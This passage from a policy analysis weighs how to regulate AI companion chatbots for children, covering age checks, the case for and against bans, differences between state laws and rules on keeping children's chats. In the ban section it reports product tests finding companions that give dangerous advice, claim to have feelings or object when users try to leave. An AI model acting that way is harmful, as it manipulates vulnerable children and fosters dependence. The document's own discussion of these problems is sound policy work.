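A limit on toys would be easier to enforce than the others because it doesn't require anyone to check a child's age. An adult usually buys the toy, and a regulator can deal with the maker or the shop.

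### How well age checks work

Age assurance methods vary widely in strength. JCOTS distinguishes between asking users for a birthdate, estimating their age from their behaviour on a platform, and checking a document such as a driving licence. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) concludes that highly effective checks work when companies implement them properly, but that users may still get around any single method. It recommends further layers of protection in app stores, operating systems and devices. It also finds that social media companies have failed to enforce their own minimum ages properly.

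Ofcom's report draws its evidence from pornography, social media and dating services, so it can't show how often children get past the checks on companion apps. But one of the report's objections applies even more strongly to these apps. A company can infer a user's age from her behaviour only after she has used the service for a while. By the time the company removes a child from a companion app, she may already have confided in the companion and grown attached to it.

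Even an imperfect age check could keep out young children who would otherwise come across a companion by accident. The children who get past it may be the most determined, and some will be the loneliest. The app would then treat them as adults. In California, for example, a company owes extra protections only to users it knows or has reason to think are minors, so a 14-year-old with an adult's account might not get the limits on flirting and session length. Companies therefore need basic safeguards for all users, however good their age checks are.

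### The case for a ban and the case against

Product tests give the most direct support for a ban, because they have repeatedly found companions that give dangerous advice, claim to have feelings or object when users leave. No trial has shown that break reminders, crisis referrals or lessons at school make up for such behaviour over months of use. Researchers can't ethically run experiments that could prove serious harm, so waiting for that proof would expose children to the products indefinitely. A ban also doesn't require lawmakers to predict every harmful thing a companion might say.

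Ambrose (2026) argues against blanket bans and age verification in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. Ambrose says these measures repeat ineffective social media policies and could cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. JCOTS also considers social media, but concludes that governments acted too slowly and that companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective. Both could be right, since a government can act slowly and also choose the wrong policy. But if voluntary commitments failed before, industry standards will probably need legal force.

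Ambrose's approach also relies on parents having the time and skill to use the controls. Some of the children most at risk have parents who lack one or the other, or live with the adults they are trying to get away from.

The definition of a companion may matter more than the age limit. In eSafety's survey of Australian children, far more had used an assistant for a personal or social reason than had used a product marketed as a companion. A ban on companion products alone would not affect most of that use, and some children who lost a companion would probably turn to an assistant. Technology companies also lobby over the definition. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that they are trying to get some of their key products exempted from state rules. A ban on every chatbot able to hold a personal conversation would cover assistants too, but it would also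 take away a tool that many children use for homework.

Isolated children have the most to lose from a ban on AI companions, because a ban alone removes a source of comfort without replacing it. Research cited in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* suggests that companions can temporarily relieve loneliness or distress, and help people explore their identity and rehearse difficult conversations. One teenager in *AI Is Turning Too Human* used Character.AI because they had "no one else to talk to". Some vulnerable children in Internet Matters' survey gave the same reason.

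The same children may also be in the most danger. The psychiatrists' academy warns that some teenagers start to prefer AI companions to friends and family, which can deepen isolation and worsen depression or anxiety. Whether a ban helps a lonely child therefore depends on whether her companion was helping her connect with other people or replacing them. Existing surveys can't show which is more common.

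Differences between states could soon provide better evidence. If New York's ban takes effect while California allows companions with restrictions, researchers could follow teenagers in both states and compare their loneliness, calls to crisis lines and the other apps they take up. They would need to start measuring before the laws change. They should also compare age groups, because a single limit at 18 treats a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old alike. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that adolescents under 15 are especially likely to see chatbots as human-like, and some describe them as friends much like their human ones. If younger teenagers also benefit less, a ban up to 14 or 15 with restrictions after that would be easier to justify than a ban for all minors.

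### Rules on children's chats

An age limit doesn't protect what children have already told a companion. The parental consent rule in the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers only children under 13, so it excludes teenagers, who make up a large share of the companion users researchers have studied. In California, Adam's Law will fill part of this gap by banning the sale of children's personal information.

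Data-protection law in Britain and the European Union goes further by letting people ask a company to erase their personal data, including data they gave it as children. That would help a woman of 18 who regrets what she told a chatbot at 15, as long as she knows the company still has it. The academy's fact sheet lists private conversations among the attractions of companions, and many teenagers probably assume their chats are private. The states' attempt to keep minors' chats out of Character.AI's sale shows that this assumption is weak.

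Safety measures can create sensitive records, such as the risk scores in Character.AI's files. A company has to scan a child's chats to detect a crisis, and it may collect a face scan or identity document to check her age. In its report, Ofcom tells services to meet their privacy obligations and to investigate the outside firms they hire for age checks.

A company can run most of these safeguards without keeping much data. It can store the result of an age check and discard the document. It can also delete transcripts after a fixed period, as the toy maker Curio says it does. Some records need to last longer, because families and regulators have relied on saved chats to find out what a companion said to a child. A company could keep flagged conversations, under a legal duty not to sell them or train models on them, and delete the rest.
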